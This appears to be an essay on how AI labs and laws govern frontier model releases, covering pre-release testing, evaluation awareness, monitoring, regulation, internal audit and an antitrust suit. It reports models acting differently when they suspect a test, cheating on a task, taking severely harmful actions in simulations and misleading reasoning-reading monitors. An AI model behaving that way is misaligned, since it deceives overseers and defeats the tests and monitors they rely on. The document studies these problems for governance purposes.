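One of Anthropic's incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search missed the relevant records, so whoever approved the finished model couldn't have taken the incident into account. Another incident involved an internal research model. A gate at public release doesn't apply to such a model if the lab never offers it to customers.

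Google's Dragonfly search engine was also far along before any final review, but unlike a frontier AI model, it could not have broken into other companies' systems during testing.

Anthropic already reviews models before deploying them internally. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates catastrophic harm from misaligned models as more likely to come from use inside the company than from use outside it, so this earlier review matters more for that danger. Public release is still the decisive point for misuse, because criminals usually can't access a model before then.

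Moving the tests to an outside body doesn't remove the danger. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests after its own incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute resumed most of its work around the beginning of October, after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering how it designed the tests. If a law had made release conditional on those tests, the government would have had to delay launches for about two months or allow them without the tests.

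### When a model suspects a test

Facebook's code behaved the same way whether or not a privacy reviewer was looking at it. Volkswagen's diesel cars are an exception among older products, because their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, but engineers had programmed it to. Frontier models increasingly detect tests even though no one intended them to.

In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. A model can consider this without acting on it. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity for more direct evidence and, in 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit, found signs of test awareness that it could connect to a specific choice the model made. The figure for other recent models was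 32% to 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reviewer can't correct for the effect.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When one extra line described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The older model therefore cheated nearly eight times as often as the new one with the extra line, but less than twice as often without it. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

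Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. This may reconcile their result with peralice's, because the extra line in that experiment also gave the model a good idea of what the benchmark measured.

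Deployment decisions often rest on benchmark results. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. If reviewers don't know which way a test is wrong, an executive who wants to launch can plausibly dismiss nearly any bad result by saying the model misunderstood the test, and will sometimes be right.

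Some problems are missed because nobody tests for them, rather than because the model recognises the test. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had not revealed misalignment as severe as the behaviour in its incidents, and said the main gap was that it had never tested that kind of situation. When it built a simulated version, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. OpenAI's lack of a test for flattery was the same kind of gap.

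### What the law requires before a release

Laws could back reviewers at AI labs, as consent orders backed some reviewers at Facebook and Twitter. The three sets of rules that now matter most come from the European Union, California and New York.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must decide in advance what level of severe risk it would accept, and must not release a model that exceeds that level. It must also give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model, normally by the day of release.

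The AI Office doesn't have to approve the model, and the company judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable. But under the Act, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives a body outside the company power over its product, though the Commission will usually use that power after people have the model. The power is also much more useful against a hosted model than against published weights.

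California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish and follow a safety framework, and must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it is released. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which few older launch rules would have covered. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

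California's SB 53 makes the promises in a developer's published framework enforceable, though it gives state officials no power to stop a launch. So a reviewer can object that a release would break the framework and therefore the law. The company can weaken the framework if it publishes the change and a justification.

SB 53 also bars retaliation against employees who assess catastrophic risks and report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report one internally. Dave, the ethics worker who quit rather than risk blowing the whistle unprotected, would have had less to fear under this law if his concern had been a catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't have helped him with racial bias or privacy.

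New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the bill close to California's law. The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers.

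| Rules | Main duties around a release | Can an outsider stop the launch? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess the risk; under the code, report to the AI Office | No approval needed, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and a report on the model | No; the state can seek penalties afterwards |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Broadly the same as California's | No; the state can seek penalties afterwards |

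Even New York's original prohibition would have let the developer judge first whether a risk was unreasonable. None of these laws makes a launch wait for an outsider's approval, which the FTC proposed requiring for Meta.

*OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government also has a framework for evaluating frontier AI, but that the White House decided not to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether federal officials could use it to delay a model's release.

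### Independent reviewers backed by law

Some people think internal vetoes can work if executives can't punish the reviewers and the reviewers can cite a legal requirement. The consent order that helped Twitter's security staff limit outsiders' access offers some support for this view.

Few reviewers at AI labs have both advantages. OpenAI's leadership chooses its own Safety Advisory Group, and the laws in California and New York mostly require a company to describe its decisions. A lab could make its reviewers more independent without a new law by having its board appoint them and by requiring directors' consent to remove them, as with Facebook's compliance officers.

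Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed a related reform in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work. They are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Schuett argued that they could find ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact for whistleblowers.

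An auditor could have routinely checked Sam Altman's statement about the three GPT-4 features against the safety board's records, so Helen Toner, then a director, would not have had to ask for proof. The auditor would not have decided whether the features were safe, and could have found the discrepancy only after it arose.

Schuett acknowledged that auditing adds friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that the value of an audit depends on who does it. Reporting separately to the board protects auditors from a vice president, but does little to protect them from an owner who controls the board, as the loss of Twitter's internal audit team under Elon Musk suggests.

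*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers what auditors should examine beyond tests of individual models, how much technical information they need, whether they should be employees or outsiders, and how often they should conduct audits. It recommends audit partly to meet the duties in the EU's code. Frequency is a particular problem for a lab that releases a model every month or two, because an annual audit would describe the process the lab used several models earlier.

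Independence also depends on who controls access, because an investigator who can work only by invitation has a reason to be tactful even when unpaid. METR (2026) was not paid for its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic could review and edit the resulting summary, although METR approved the final text. OpenAI set the scope of METR's Hugging Face investigation and could redact non-public information. METR wrote that it was aware that its work might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

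Better protection would make it easier for reviewers to refuse a release, but it wouldn't improve their tests. Even with complete power to block Mythos 5, Anthropic's auditors might have seen no reason to use it.

### The argument against self-governance

Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former OpenAI director, were more pessimistic. They had voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days. In The Economist in May 2024, they argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments must therefore regulate AI companies.

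The OpenAI board's experience is good evidence because the company had an unusually strong form of internal control. Its nonprofit board had no duty to maximise profits and had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. When it did so, employees and investors forced it to reverse the decision. If even that board couldn't enforce its decision, an advisory group appointed by the chief executive has little reason to expect that it could enforce its own.

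But Toner and McCauley were also defending a decision that had gone badly for them, and a dispute about whether directors could trust Altman differs from one about whether a model was safe. Two directors who joined later, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied by citing the law firm's review, which had not identified product safety as a cause of the dismissal. Toner and McCauley's argument that the board could not control the company when a lot of money was at stake doesn't depend on safety having caused the dismissal.

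The vetoes that held at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI don't refute them either, because they claimed only that self-governance isn't reliable, which can be true even if a company often makes the right decision. High-ranking employees from several labs agree about the pressure. In July 2026, they signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

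Their remedy, an outside regulator, is harder to defend than their diagnosis. The regulator would need good tests, secure facilities and legal powers it can use quickly, and the FTC's experience with Meta suggests that it may lack such powers. But it wouldn't lose revenue by refusing a launch, while a reviewer inside the company always faces some pressure to protect revenue.

### Releasing gradually and watching

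Many labs prefer to release models in stages and monitor them rather than depend on a single release decision. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulations of deployment, and attempts by auditors to provoke bad behaviour. This addresses the problem of a late gate, because monitoring starts before release. It also suits a product whose tests are unreliable, since some faults appear only in real use.

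Gradual release works best for faults that are common and visible. Suppose a lab gives a model to 10,000 people who each have 20 conversations a week, and the model does something seriously harmful once in every million conversations. The lab has only an 18% chance of seeing a case in the first week, and about a 55% chance within four weeks. If it then releases the model to 500 million people who use it as often, there will be about 10,000 cases a week. The trial could easily miss this fault, though it would probably have caught the flattering version of GPT-4o if the lab had known what to look for.

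Monitors also have to recognise the harm. Developers typically monitor an AI model with another that reads its actions and written reasoning (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties this depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Anthropic tested its monitors on records of its incidents. Those that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious case, because the reasoning led them to classify the situation as simulated. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. That is a good argument for monitors that can stop a model immediately, though Anthropic built and tested them after it knew what had gone wrong.

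A staged release still needs a veto. Somebody has to decide whether to expand from 10,000 users to a million, and somebody has to be able to reverse that decision. By the time a reversal is considered, customers will have started to depend on the model, and executives may demand clear evidence of harm before taking it away. A lab could avoid this by making each expansion subject to a blocking review, with the release staying at its current size unless reviewers approve. Without such a rule, a staged release is closer to a launch followed by an advisory review.

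### The lawsuit over slowing down

Labs could make it easier to block a release by agreeing that none of them will release models that fail certain tests. A reviewer would then no longer have to worry that blocking a launch would lose customers to a rival. But agreements between competitors to hold back products can break antitrust law.

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on behalf of subscribers across the United States. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of making an illegal agreement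 that would reduce the value of their subscriptions.

The plaintiffs object to companies using an agreement as a "shortcut" that replaces "individual accountability" with collective restraint. Under their theory, a company may still slow down by itself, so OpenAI was free to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, and an ordinary internal veto carries no antitrust risk.

The plaintiffs may have trouble proving that an agreement existed. The complaint, as reported, relies heavily on public statements, and several executives can publicly favour a slowdown without promising each other anything. But even a weak lawsuit could affect reviewers. A cautious company lawyer might tell safety staff not to discuss with their counterparts at other companies which test results would stop a release, and shared standards are hard to write without such conversations.

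Under the plaintiffs' theory, a lab could use the clause about competitors in its own policy to lower its safeguards because a rival had done so, but two labs would risk a lawsuit if they agreed to keep their safeguards high.

Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. The plaintiffs say they wouldn't object if the companies asked for an exemption. The companies may not get much help from the White House, since President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and has described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".
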